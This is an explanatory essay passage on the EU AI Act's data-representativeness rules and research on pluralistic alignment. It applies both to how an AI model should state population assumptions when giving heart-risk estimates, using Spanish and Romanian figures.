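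Article 10(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires the data for high-risk systems to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is meant to operate, as far as its purpose requires. Article 10(3) adds that the data must be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups the system will be used on. A heart tool for Spanish clinics should therefore suit Spain, but its makers may also have to consider the migrants those clinics treat.

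These requirements don't apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, which include many medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026). Makers of most systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if they later change the design significantly, but those whose systems are meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

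The requirements may not apply to a general chatbot, because they depend on the purpose its maker intends. If a company doesn't offer its chatbot as a medical product, Article 10(4) may not protect a user who asks about chest pain. The Act also doesn't specify what an assistant should do when it can't determine which setting a user is in.

### From values to frequencies

Researchers ask a similar question about whose values a language model should represent. Developers often train models on the combined preferences of many raters. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) warns that this may build in a single consensus set of values, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) refers to a "Silicon Valley default." *Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to make models serve people whose values differ.

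In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An *Overton* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A *steerable* model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in a target population would. Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed 70 works on this and related subjects, add that researchers have to say whose judgements count as the standard, which could be those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

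The same ideas don't fully apply to health risks, because a risk estimate, unlike a preference, can be factually wrong. If 59 of 1,000 men in Spain with certain measurements have a heart attack or stroke, no opinion survey could make that number 140. But a man who would rather accept a 10% risk than take a daily tablet isn't making a factual mistake, even if hardly anyone agrees with him.

The distributional version transfers worst to risk estimates. If 30% of people prefer caution and 70% don't, a model that reflects both views in those proportions may represent them fairly. But if the assistant told a random 30% of the men with the same clues that their risk was 14.0%, and told the rest 5.9%, many would get the wrong figure by chance. The weighted mix at least gives the same estimate to everyone with the same clues.

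Letting users steer the assistant transfers better, within limits. An assistant can correctly estimate the risk for someone living in Romania when a user asks it to. Preferring that estimate doesn't make it apply to the user, but he can choose how cautious he wants the advice to be. The question of whose values count therefore applies more directly to the threshold, where Thoma and Clatterbuck et al. disagree with automatically assuming that every system should be risk neutral.

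The Overton version is useful when the data leave several estimates open. An assistant could give the Spanish and Romanian figures and explain which population each describes. These figures differ from opinions because a study of migrants could show that both are wrong for this man. Where good data exist, listing every proposed figure would make the answer less clear.

A model can get the overall average right while being wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two percentages still gets the average exactly right. The same can happen with risk judgments. An assistant that swapped the risks for equal numbers of men in Spain and Romania, giving 14.0% to those in Spain and 5.9% to those in Romania, would have the correct average of just under 10% but give every man the wrong advice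 at the 10% threshold.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier method that combined several models, each meant to represent one community, and weighted them by the communities' shares of the population. The weights don't help if the models misrepresent their communities, and this is hard to test. In medicine, researchers can sometimes test each population's risk estimate by counting who falls ill. They should do so before trusting a combined estimate, especially since SCORE2's Romanian figure is based on less data than its Spanish one.

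### Telling the user what the system assumed

An assistant that has to use a default population can at least identify it. Gemini never did so in Wong's experiment. Wong suggests that the assistant ask where the patient is or state the uncertainty.

A useful statement would give the assumption, the figure that follows from it, and how the figure would change if the assumption were false. The assistant could tell the man in Spain, "Your risk is 5.9% if you live in Spain. With the same measurements, it would be 14.0% if you lived in Romania." It could add that the Spanish figure may be too low for someone who grew up in Romania. This is much more useful than a warning that "results may vary," because he can compare the assumption with facts he knows and see whether those facts matter.

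People don't reliably work out the reference class for themselves. In a 2005 study, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like these. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most popular answer was that it would rain tomorrow for 30% of the time. People who have heard such forecasts all their lives can still misunderstand what the percentage refers to, so a heart risk without a stated population is probably at least as confusing.

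That study shows why designers should name the population, but it doesn't show whether doing so would improve people's decisions. Designers could test this by giving some people only the 5.9% figure and others both figures, then asking which figure applies to someone who has just moved. They would learn even more by checking whether people who don't fit the assumption correct it.

Where the statement appears probably matters too, since a warning can come too late, as in Kempermann and colleagues' weight-loss example. If a false assumption could make advice dangerous, the assistant should ask about it before giving the advice. For a smaller uncertainty, the assistant can state its assumption clearly next to the figure instead of asking, because the man can correct the country if it is wrong and otherwise read on.
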